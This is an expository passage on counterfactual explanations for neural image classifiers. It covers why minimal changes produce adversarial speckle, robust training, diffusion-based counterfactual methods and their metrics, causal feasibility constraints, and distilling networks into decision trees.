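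For deep networks, the arithmetic only gives a rough sense of scale. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, but the network's hidden layers alter the sum.

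### Better distances and possible images

Wachter and colleagues blamed the speckle on two faults in research on adversarial examples. They thought its distance measures were poor, because most favoured small changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. They also thought the altered images lay slightly outside the "space of real-images" and so did not describe a possible world.

Their experiments show how much the choice of distance matters. They asked what would have given each of five law students an average predicted grade, using a network whose inputs were earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race (0 for white, 1 for black). With plain squared distance, the answers included races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search returned impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With race still restricted, the distance they recommend left the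 grade averages unchanged and gave readable answers, such as that a student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. For both black students, the answer also changed their race to white, which revealed a bias in the model.

Those repairs depended on knowing what the inputs meant. A grade average of 8.4 is obviously wrong, but every value in a speckled image is a legitimate brightness. In the linear example above, a better distance measure changes the pattern of the noise without giving it meaning. Suppose all the weights are the same size. Moving the score by 3 then takes either a change of 0.002 in every value, which produces a faint haze, or a change from 0 to 1 in 300 of them. The haze is about 22 times closer to the original in straight-line distance, but the two changes are equal under the sum of absolute changes. If some weights are larger, a search using that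 sum changes those values first and produces scattered specks. Neither the haze nor the specks show anything a person would recognise.

Browne and Swift make the same point with an experiment by Su and colleagues, who found that altering a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to make a network give at least one wrong answer. A one-pixel change is as sparse as possible and often visible, yet it explains nothing. The experiment seems to refute the idea that sparsity is sufficient, though it leaves open whether some other distance would work.

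Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a reason to doubt that any distance measure would exclude adversarial examples. An adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so even a distance that matched human vision would count it as very near, and the search would still return it. He leaves this as an open empirical question.

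In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that a suitable distance can separate meaningful changes from noise. They measure distance by how much an image change alters the hidden layers of a second network, one trained to resist adversarial examples. They search only images that a generator (a network trained to produce realistic images) can make. The search starts with a path from the original to a real example of the foil, then moves the far end towards the original as long as the classifier still outputs the foil. On three image datasets, their method outperformed earlier methods that also searched among a generator's images.

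The distance measure probably does not explain the whole result. A network trained to ignore speckle should barely react to it, so speckle should be a short distance by this measure too, as Freiesleben's argument implies. The generator and the starting point probably explain much of the result, and Zaher and colleagues themselves call the starting point critical.

Browne and Swift dispute the claim about impossible images by pointing out that adversarial images still fool networks after someone has printed them and photographed the prints with a poor camera, so such images can exist in the physical world. But Wachter and colleagues can grant this and still maintain that such an image would hardly ever arise unless someone made it on purpose. Browne and Swift concede that there may be some truth in this.

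Zaher and colleagues, who side with Browne and Swift on this point, later cited several studies that found adversarial examples among realistic images, including generated ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs that standard networks misclassify but that networks trained to resist adversarial examples classify correctly. It traces the errors to the same kind of imperceptible pattern. So even when an image is realistic, a person may not be able to see what made the difference.

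### Is meaning what is missing?

Browne and Swift reject both of these accounts and conclude that the difference is meaning: income means something to people, unlike the brightness of a pixel. A person can understand an explanation that cites her income, even if she objects to it, but the search for the smallest change treats incomes and pixels alike as numbers.

One of Freiesleben's two objections is that if meaningful inputs were enough to turn an adversarial example into an explanation, nobody would need special methods to attack models that use named inputs, yet such methods exist. In his example, a loan applicant gets her loan by falsely adding two pets to the form. This objection seems weak, because "You would have got the loan if you had owned two more pets" is easy to understand and gives the applicant an excellent reason to complain. The change works as both an attack and an explanation,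 as Browne and Swift would expect.

His other, stronger objection is that some methods produce meaningful counterfactuals for images while working only with pixels. In the nearest-neighbour experiment by Barceló and colleagues, for example, changing 13 pixels turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. None of those pixels means anything alone, but together they form a visible part of a 9. A person needs a change that means something as a whole, and using individual inputs with names is only the easiest way to get one. The speckle that image networks yield must therefore be due partly to the networks, and not only to pixels.

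### Does the network have to be wrong?

Freiesleben proposes distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether the network must make a mistake. He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that gets a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to be near the original, not the nearest such input.

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, he imagines a perfect classifier that gives the true label to every image that has one. A picture of a 3 could still have a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking 9, but it would have no adversarial example because this classifier makes no mistakes. He also explains why the search for a counterfactual so often finds an image that a real network misclassifies. Training images cover a tiny part of all possible images, and images from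 different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's answer for it is unreliable.

The argument shows that the two ideas differ, but it is less helpful for loans, where often no true label exists. As Browne and Swift observe, we can check a prediction that a photograph shows a tennis ball by looking at the photograph, but a bank's decision *makes* someone a refused applicant. An explanation can also be readable when the network is wrong. If a network called a dog a cat because of a pointed ear, we would easily understand the error. Freiesleben requires a counterfactual *explanation* to present the changed input in a way that a person can understand. By that definition the speckle is a counterfactual but not yet an explanation, which is close to Browne and Swift's view.

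### Noise that carries information

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged the view that the speckle is just a defect that misleads the network and carries no information about cats or dogs. Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, added faint noise until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting collection is full of mistakes, such as a plain picture of a dog labelled "cat".

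A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. In a harder version, each new label was determined by the old one, so that, for instance, every dog was labelled a cat. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right, even though the visible content of its training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Only the noise in those images could have taught it the correct classes.

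Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. They call these patterns useful, non-robust features. The patterns are non-robust because a small, deliberate change to an image can make them indicate a wrong label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns as readily as it learns ears and tails.

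Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a mathematical example of how this can happen. Suppose a model must sort images into two classes. One visible feature indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time. Another 10,000 faint features each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Each faint feature alone predicts the class barely better than chance, but the average of all of them is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. A model trained for accuracy will therefore use the faint features. If someone then shifts each of them by 0.06 towards the other class, the average is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any model that is right at least 99 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19 per cent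 of the time on inputs altered in this way.

If a network does use such patterns, the speckle correctly explains why it classified the image as "dog" and not "cat", but a person can't read it. Ilyas and colleagues add that as long as the network relies on these features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A method that turns the speckle into something recognisable may hide what the network used.

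The experimental result has held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how research groups that had doubted it replicated and extended it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports the same kind of feature in medical images, where a doctor might particularly want to know what a network is using. However, *Natural Jammers* cites a 2023 argument that these features are shortcuts, useful only to networks trained on labelled examples.

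But not all adversarial noise contains such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. They then looked for noise that exploits only a quirk of one trained network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights and tested the noise on those. They counted the noise as exploiting a quirk if it moved the other networks' average output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes.

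| Largest change to any pixel value | Share of successful adversarial examples that were quirks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that alters a network's output, and the smallest changes were mostly quirks of individual networks. These quirks were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately produced noise that would not affect the other networks, ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts returned 86 per cent of the images to their original class. An explanation based on such noise is still true of the network it was produced for, but it may not be true of that network after retraining.

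*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another reason why the speckle is unreadable. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units and interfere with one another. An adversarial change could then work by slightly activating many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that those with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial changes, and that training for resistance reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same reduction in a real image network, but could not vary superposition there to test whether vulnerability changed with it. If they are right, the speckle may combine fragments of many features that would each make sense alone, and it would be a mistake to look for a single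 hidden pattern in it.

### Training networks to resist the noise

If networks produce speckle because they use patterns that people can't see, then training them not to use those patterns should help. The standard method is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, it finds the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. A pattern that a tiny change can reverse no longer helps the network reduce its error. People call the resulting networks robust.

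*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) describes searches that adjust an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. An ordinary network generally gives a grainy version of the original. Santurkar and colleagues had already shown that with a robust network, the result looks strikingly like the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect in networks made robust by another method, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, so the effect is not limited to adversarial training.

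In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) also found the converse. They trained networks so that their gradients would match what people see, and the networks became more robust. Robust networks also need larger changes. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the smallest change that affected real features of the data moved pixel values by up to 0.013 on average for an ordinary network and 0.051 for a robust one.

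This is the best evidence against a simple reading of Browne and Swift. The inputs are still pixels and the search is the same, but it now produces something a person can recognise. A milder version of their view is consistent with this evidence, because they also say that what matters is how the meanings inside the network relate to those of the person who wants the explanation. Robust training seems to bring these meanings closer together.

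Robustness reduces accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues' example suggests. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network classified 94.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their robust one 87.8 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, the ordinary network was right 0.7 per cent of the time and the robust one 61.6 per cent. More robustness also does not always improve explanations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients matched human perception best at an intermediate level of robustness and became less readable beyond it.

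A more basic limitation is that robust training replaces the network. A hospital that wants to know why its present classifier flagged a scan learns little from a different classifier whose decisions are easier to explain. Zaher and colleagues get around this by using a robust network only as a guide when they explain ordinary networks. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) also uses a robust classifier to steer changes to images. It cites a finding that a standard classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so high accuracy alone does not make the gradients a reliable guide.

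With a guide, we can still easily check validity by running the changed image through the original network, but it is harder to tell whether the visible part of the change altered the output. Freiesleben describes the same problem with loans. A changed application that is not the nearest one may also change the applicant's gender, and she may then think her gender mattered when it made no difference. Likewise, a picture of a dog may have gained some speckle along with whiskers and pointed ears, and the network may have responded only to the speckle.

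### What opening the box would change

The smallest change can be unreadable even when every weight is open to inspection, as it was for the linear model that sorted 3s from 7s with one weight per pixel.

Wachter and colleagues were right that someone can explain why a model didn't give a different result without examining its internals. They also claimed that the person receiving the explanation doesn't need to understand the model. This is true for loans because the bank's form already describes the applicant in terms she knows. For a photograph, however, the search for a counterfactual can change patterns that only the network uses, and then even a correct explanation doesn't help a person understand the result.

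## Making the changed input realistic

Robust training makes the changes readable, but it requires replacing the network. Most researchers who want to explain an existing image classifier leave it unchanged and search only among images that a generator can make, as Zaher and colleagues did.

### Searching among a generator's images

An autoencoder is a neural network that can serve as a simple image generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstructions look like the originals. A code of a few hundred numbers can hold little random pixel noise, and the decoder has learned to produce only images that resemble its training photographs. Small changes within the space of codes (the "latent space") therefore tend to alter a face or an object, whereas small changes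 made directly to pixels alter the image's fine-grained noise.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, turned this into a method for finding counterfactuals. The encoder first converts the original image x into a code z. The generator G converts z into an image, the classifier f evaluates that image, and the gradient runs backward through both networks to show how each number in z should change. The method adjusts z slightly and repeats until the classifier gives the foil. The image decoded at that point is the counterfactual. The search minimises

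L(x, G(z)) + λ·ℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

- L measures how far the generated image is from the original.
- ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the foil y′.
- λ weighs the two against each other, as in the loss of Wachter and colleagues.

The main difference from that loss is that G(z) replaces x′, so the search can return only inputs that the generator can produce.

Restricting the search to the generator's outputs can make the counterfactual farther from the original input. Suppose that all real inputs lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², that the generator has learned this curve exactly, so G(z) = (z, z²), and that the classifier gives the foil when x₂ is at least 1. From (0.5, 0.25), the nearest input with the foil is (0.5, 1), at a distance of 0.75, but this point is off the curve, so it isn't realistic. The search through codes moves z from 0.5 to 1 and returns (1, 1), which is realistic but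 about 0.90 away.

Joshi and colleagues used the method to look for bias in two networks that classified hair as black or blond. They trained one on all the available faces with either hair colour, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. They then used a third network to check whether each counterfactual had changed the person's apparent gender along with the hair. Apparent gender changed in 17 per cent of cases for the first classifier and 43 per cent for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5 and 50 per cent.

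### From patches to adversarial generators

Other early methods used generators more sparingly or not at all. The Contrastive Explanations Method (Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2018) still searched among pixels and used an autoencoder only to penalise unrealistic results. Olson, Khanna and colleagues tried it on frames from Atari games in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They found it hard to tune and got images full of "snow".

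In 2019, Goyal and colleagues copied regions from a real photograph of the foil class into the original instead of generating new content, and looked for the fewest regions that would change the output. The result could still look odd, for example when the animals in the two photographs were in different poses. In the same year, Chang and colleagues searched for the regions that would change the output most if an existing generator filled them with new content. They altered the image mainly to map which regions were important.

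Searching a whole latent space is more flexible, but an ordinary autoencoder leaves "holes" in that space, where codes decode into nothing recognisable. Variational autoencoders reduce the problem by training the codes to follow a simple, known distribution. Generative adversarial networks instead train the generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. They produce sharper images but have no encoder, so explaining a given photograph requires a separate procedure to find its code.

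### Diffusion models

Since about 2022, most of this work has used diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to photographs, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, these methods add enough noise to the original photograph to obscure its details but not its general layout. They then remove the noise gradually, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the foil.

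DiME (Jeanneret and colleagues, 2022) was the first method of this kind. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, keep its loss, which has three parts:

λ_c·L_class + λ_p·L_perc + λ_l·L₁

L_class falls as the classifier's probability for the foil rises. L_perc penalises differences from the original in structure and appearance, and L₁ penalises differences between individual pixels. The method tries λ_c at 8, 10 and 15 in turn until the output changes, and keeps the other two weights at 30 and 0.05.

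The classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a half-noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore completes the denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image. With 60 steps, that takes roughly 1,800 passes through the diffusion model. A faster successor, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in a single calculation. If the noisy image is a·(clean image) + b·(noise), it subtracts b times the predicted noise and divides by a. *FiRe* (2026) notes that the estimate may be wrong enough to make the classifier's gradients unstable.

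Guo and colleagues tested this shortcut on a task that adds or removes a smile. With the one-step estimate alone, the share of images whose classification changed fell from 97 to 55 per cent, and the images became much less realistic. Making the classifier's influence eight times stronger raised the share to 100 per cent but left visible artefacts. Adding a mask solved the problem. At each step, the method finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5 per cent for smiles) and allows changes only there and in a narrow margin around them. The masked method was over 30 times faster than DiME.

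ACE (Jeanneret and colleagues, 2023) searches for an adversarial example, but repeatedly noises and denoises the image during the search, which filters out most of the speckle. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also starts from an adversarial attack. It prunes the attack's gradient and confines the edit to a region that another explanation method has marked as important, so that it can explain ordinary classifiers without the help of a robust one.

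*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on faces. It works with compressed codes instead of pixels. Its generator is a flow-matching model, which at each moment predicts the direction in which the code should move to become a realistic image. The classifier's gradient gives a second direction, towards the foil, and the two can conflict. When they do, CLEAR splits the gradient into a part that directly opposes the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the right-angled part and weakens the opposing part, removing it altogether once the angle between the two directions reaches 120 degrees. Compressing and decompressing an image also alters parts that should stay the same, so CLEAR finally pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region. It runs 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME.

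### Measuring realism, validity and closeness

Validity is the simplest property to measure. It is measured by the flip rate, which is the share of attempts in which the classifier assigns the changed image to the foil class.

For realism, the standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a network trained on photographs, and compares the averages and spreads of the features that the network computes. For a single feature with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it would be

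(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and identical sets of images score 0. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a counterfactual method that changed nothing would therefore get the best score. To avoid this, a variant called sFID splits the photographs in two, makes counterfactuals from one half and compares them with the other.

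Researchers measure closeness in several ways. For faces, they use a face-recognition network to score how similar the two people look, up to a maximum of 1, and count how many labelled attributes, such as a beard or glasses, have changed. The table shows results for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. DiVE (2021) uses a variational autoencoder.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
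|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE (2021) | not reported | 107.0 | not reported | not reported | 7.41 |
| DiME (2022) | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| ACE (2023) | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| CLEAR (2026) | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Realism has improved, but by less than the FID scores indicate. From DiME to CLEAR, FID fell by a factor of eight and sFID by only a little over a third. Part of the gap arises because sFID can't approach 0, as even two sets of real photographs differ. But MaskDiME and CLEAR also leave most of each photograph untouched, which lowers their FID, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *CounterFlow* (2026) computes FID separately against the original class and the foil class, which gives higher values than comparing with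 a whole test set.

Faces are also an easy case because they all have a similar layout. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, DiME had a flip rate of 0 when turning sorrel horses into zebras or the reverse. The version of ACE in the table reached 47 per cent and MaskDiME reached 99.7 per cent, though MaskDiME's FID was 32.5.

### The generator is a black box too

The generator is itself a large network whose weights have no readable meaning, so this method uses one uninterpretable network to help explain another. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that it shifts the task of learning what realistic data look like from the classifier to the generator. The picture may then be convincing because the generator has learned what a smile looks like, regardless of what the classifier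 has learned.

In one example, the goal is to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a classifier labels it a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, a second method returned something like an adversarial example, and a search through a generator's codes returned a plausible 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't use validity to determine which of them best reflects what the classifier has learned.

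The problem is worst when the classifier relies on something the generator can't draw. For example, Boreiko and colleagues found a classifier that had come to associate a watermark with the class "Granny Smith", a green apple. Of the 1,300 training images for that class, 90 had watermarks, and 53 of those carried the mark of the picture agency iStockphoto.

To see how a generator could hide this, suppose that the classifier's score for "Granny Smith" is

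4·W + 2·A − 2,

where W is the strength of the watermark and A is how much the object looks like an apple, both between 0 and 1. It outputs "Granny Smith" if the score is at least 0. A photograph of a bell pepper has W = 0 and A = 0.2, so its score is −1.6. The smallest change that gives the foil is to add a watermark of strength 0.4. But if the generator has learned only from clean photographs, every image it makes has W = 0. The search has to raise A all the way to 1, a change of 0.8, and the viewer watches a pepper turn into an apple. She will naturally conclude that the classifier recognises apples by their appearance.

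That explanation contains nothing false, since the classifier would output "Granny Smith" for the second picture, but it misleads because it leaves out a change half the size. None of the measures in the table would reveal the omission, because they are computed only on the images the method produced.

Comparing the classifier's output for an image with its output for the generator's reconstruction takes little compute. If the outputs differ, the generator has lost something that the classifier uses. In the same example, a pepper with a full-strength watermark scores 2.4, but encoding and decoding the image removes the watermark and lowers the score to −1.6 before the search begins. This check can only detect the loss of features that are present in the original image, so it would not have helped with the clean photograph.

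A generator can also add changes that the classifier ignores. In the hair experiment, even the classifier trained on all the faces gave counterfactuals that changed the apparent gender of 46 per cent of black-haired men. The reported averages imply that men made up only about 6 per cent of the blond faces, so a generator trained on similar photographs would have had few examples of blond men. It might turn a man into a woman when it makes his hair blond because most blond people in its training data were women. The classifier might have learned the same association. Comparing the two classifiers is more informative than either figure alone, because any difference between their results with the same generator must come from the classifiers.

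### Separating the classifier from the generator

The most direct response is to do without a generator. Boreiko and colleagues searched directly over pixels, using a robust classifier and a distance measure that favours changes concentrated on the object. Text-like marks kept appearing when the foil was "Granny Smith", which led them to inspect the training images. When the foil was "white shark", the search often produced a grid, and many training photographs of white sharks showed the bars of a diver's cage. But in a study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged only 38 per cent of the images realistic.

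They then tested the watermark by pasting it onto test photographs. The share of "Granny Smith" answers that were correct fell from 90 to 53 per cent for an ordinary classifier, and from 90 to 68 per cent for a much more accurate one. This seems to me the most convincing kind of evidence, because it tests the original classifier with a feature someone chose, without using a generator. It requires a hypothesis about which feature to paste, which the counterfactuals supplied.

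A second approach is to plant the flaw so that researchers know the right answer. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added a small copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier on them. They then trained a second network, with different starting weights, to imitate the first. If a counterfactual changed the original's output but not the imitation's, they treated that counterfactual as a quirk of one set of weights.

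| Method | Flip rate | Share of flips that carried over | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Bender and colleagues' method | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

The last column comes from a simulated user who knew the truth and used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. DiME changed the output in nearly nine cases out of ten, yet its counterfactuals were almost useless for repairing the classifier. Without the tag, 91 per cent of its flips had carried over, so a method's performance on ordinary faces is a poor guide to how it will perform on a flawed classifier. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME, gives a likely reason. The guidance stops as soon as the output changes, and a vulnerable classifier may change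 its output before the image has visibly changed.

Bender and colleagues' method follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier and checks each result against the original. It also uses a diffusion model. On a synthetic dataset of squares, the share of flips that carried over to the original classifier fell from 96 to 41 per cent when the diffusion model was removed. So generators help to exclude quirks, though not all of them. But checking against the original classifier can't detect a change that the generator can't draw, because neither network receives such an image.

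Another test passes one classifier's counterfactuals to other classifiers. If an image changed to look less blond to the first classifier also lowers the output of a network that recognises women, the first classifier may be using gender. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) warns that the second classifier may have flaws of its own. If a "beach" classifier really responds to the absence of cows, its output won't change when a counterfactual for "cow" removes the beach.

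Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, change one visual component at a time and count an edit only if it changes the real classifier's output and can be shown to have changed the intended component. The method revealed that a classifier trained to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars on railways relied on a central view down a receding track. Correcting this raised average accuracy across the combinations of car and track from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. Each edit takes a single step, which makes the method up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones. The available components and the decoder still limit what the method can reveal.

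Altmeyer and colleagues propose using the classifier itself to make counterfactuals realistic. They add two penalties to Wachter's loss. The first keeps the classifier's raw score for the foil high, on the theory that this score reflects how typical an input is of the class as the classifier has learned it. The second discourages inputs for which the classifier does not clearly favor one class. They measure "unfaithfulness" as the average distance between a counterfactual and examples of the foil sampled from the classifier, and "implausibility" as the average distance to real examples.

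On Californian housing data with ordinary networks, their method scored 3.69 for unfaithfulness and 1.94 for implausibility, while a generator-based method scored 3.96 and 0.58. The generator's counterfactuals looked far more like real data but were somewhat further from what the classifiers had learned. With networks trained to model the data as well as classify it, the two methods were nearly equal on both measures. This supports their claim that realism and faithfulness coincide when the classifier has learned realistic patterns. But the evidence is not fully independent, because their search optimises much the same score they use to draw the examples for measuring unfaithfulness. The differences in unfaithfulness were also tiny on handwritten digits, such as 0.243 against 0.248 for a simple network.

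There is some confusion over what counts as a successful counterfactual. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls a counterfactual "false" if it changes the opacity of a watermark and leaves the real feature unchanged. That label is reasonable if the counterfactual is meant to describe the object in the photograph, but the "false" counterfactual correctly explains a classifier that relies on watermarks.

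### A realistic record can be an impossible path

In loan and job applications, the inputs already have meanings, and researchers use generators to avoid improbable combinations of them. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) applied the search through codes to help people improve an unfavourable decision. However, even when the changed record is realistic, the applicant may be unable to achieve it.

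In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) give the example of a counterfactual that raises someone's education to a master's degree but leaves her age the same. She can't get the degree without growing older, but many people her age may already have one, so a generator trained on the data could still produce this record. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) makes the general point that a counterfactual's position in a dense region of data shows only that it could be some observed person.

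*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced DiCE, found that over a third of the method's counterfactuals involving education were infeasible. Most of these raised the person's degree without raising their age.

Mahajan and colleagues change the distance measure. For a feature with known causes, their measure compares the new value with the value those causes would produce, instead of with the old value. Suppose the applicant is 24, a master's takes two years, and a step up in education counts the same as one year of age. By the usual measure, "master's at 24" is at a distance of 1 and "master's at 26" is at a distance of 3, so the search favors the impossible record. A causal model that adds the years of study to her present age predicts 26. By the new measure, "master's at 24" is at a distance of 3 (1 for the degree and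 2 for the difference from the predicted age), while "master's at 26" is at a distance of only 1.

This requires knowing the causal model, which Mahajan and colleagues say can't be derived from data alone. Simple rules are easier to write down but cruder. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) requires age to rise whenever education does, which would still allow someone to earn a doctorate in a single year. It also adds weaker constraints that an algorithm infers from statistical patterns in the data.

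*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) disputes the whole approach. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, setting a feature by intervention cuts it off from its causes. If age is a cause of education, then setting education to "master's" doesn't change age. The disagreement is partly about the direction of causation, since Mahajan and colleagues treat the added years as an effect of studying, and an intervention doesn't cut off effects. It is also about what the counterfactual is for. "The model would have accepted you at 24 with a master's" is poor advice, but it may be a true and useful statement about the model.

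Causal constraints can therefore hide a model's flaw, just as a generator that can't draw watermarks can. Wachter and colleagues' search exposed the bias in their model of law students' grades because it could change a student's race. A method that permits only feasible changes would have kept race fixed and recommended a better exam score.

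## Explaining a simpler copy of the network

Methods that use a generator still search the original network for a counterfactual, whereas an older approach searches a simpler model. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a second model, usually a decision tree, to reproduce them. The second model is called a surrogate, and training it this way is called distillation. The nearest counterfactual in a tree is easy to find, so a why-not question that might require a long search in the network requires very little searching in the tree.

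However, the answer describes the tree, and it applies to the network only where the two agree. The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of test inputs for which they give the same output. If a tree matches a bank's network on 9,800 of 10,000 loan applications, its fidelity is 98 per cent.

### From rule extraction to soft trees

In the 1990s, researchers called this approach rule extraction. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed the techniques in 1995. In the same year, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which builds a tree with "m-of-n" tests (State, Ruggieri and Turini, *REASONX*, 2026). One test might be whether a loan applicant has at least two of three things: a permanent job, a guarantor and collateral.

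A tree trained directly on the original data would be just as readable, but Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give two reasons to train it on a network's outputs instead. Every test in a tree divides the data, so the tests near the bottom depend on few examples and tend to pick up accidental patterns. A trained network can label any number of new inputs, which gives those tests more examples to learn from. Its outputs are also more informative than plain labels. If the network gives a handwritten digit a 90 per cent chance of being an 8 and a 9 per cent chance of being a 3, the tree can learn that this 8 looks slightly like a 3.

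Frosst and Hinton used "soft" trees, in which each test multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. A tree with eight levels of tests classified 94.45 per cent of digits correctly when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 per cent when trained on a mixture of those labels and the network's outputs. The network itself classified 99.21 per cent correctly.

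The weights of each test can be viewed as an image. One test, which separates 3s from 8s, responds to the two areas where extra ink would close the loops of a 3. This comes close to answering "why a 3 and not an 8?" But each test is a linear formula over all the pixels, so the smallest change that reverses its result would be faint speckle rather than extra ink, as with the linear model that sorted 3s from 7s.

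### Copying an agent

Agents are harder to copy than classifiers because their actions affect which states they reach next. A decision tree trained on a network's games learns only from states that the network reached. One mistake may lead the tree to a state unlike any of these, where another mistake is likely.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, started from an existing method called DAGGER, which addresses this problem. DAGGER lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each state that the tree reached, adds these examples to the training data, and trains a new tree. Their own method, VIPER, also takes into account how much each decision matters. It picks training examples in proportion to

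V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the estimated future reward in state s if the agent follows the network's policy, and min Q(s, a) is the estimate if it first takes the worst available action.

In the video game Pong, for instance, suppose the ball is far away and the estimates for the three possible actions are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, which gives this state a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the estimates might be 0.90, −0.80 and −1.00, which gives a weight of 1.90. VIPER would pick the second state 95 times as often as the first. The tree can stay small because it doesn't need to copy distinctions that hardly affect the score.

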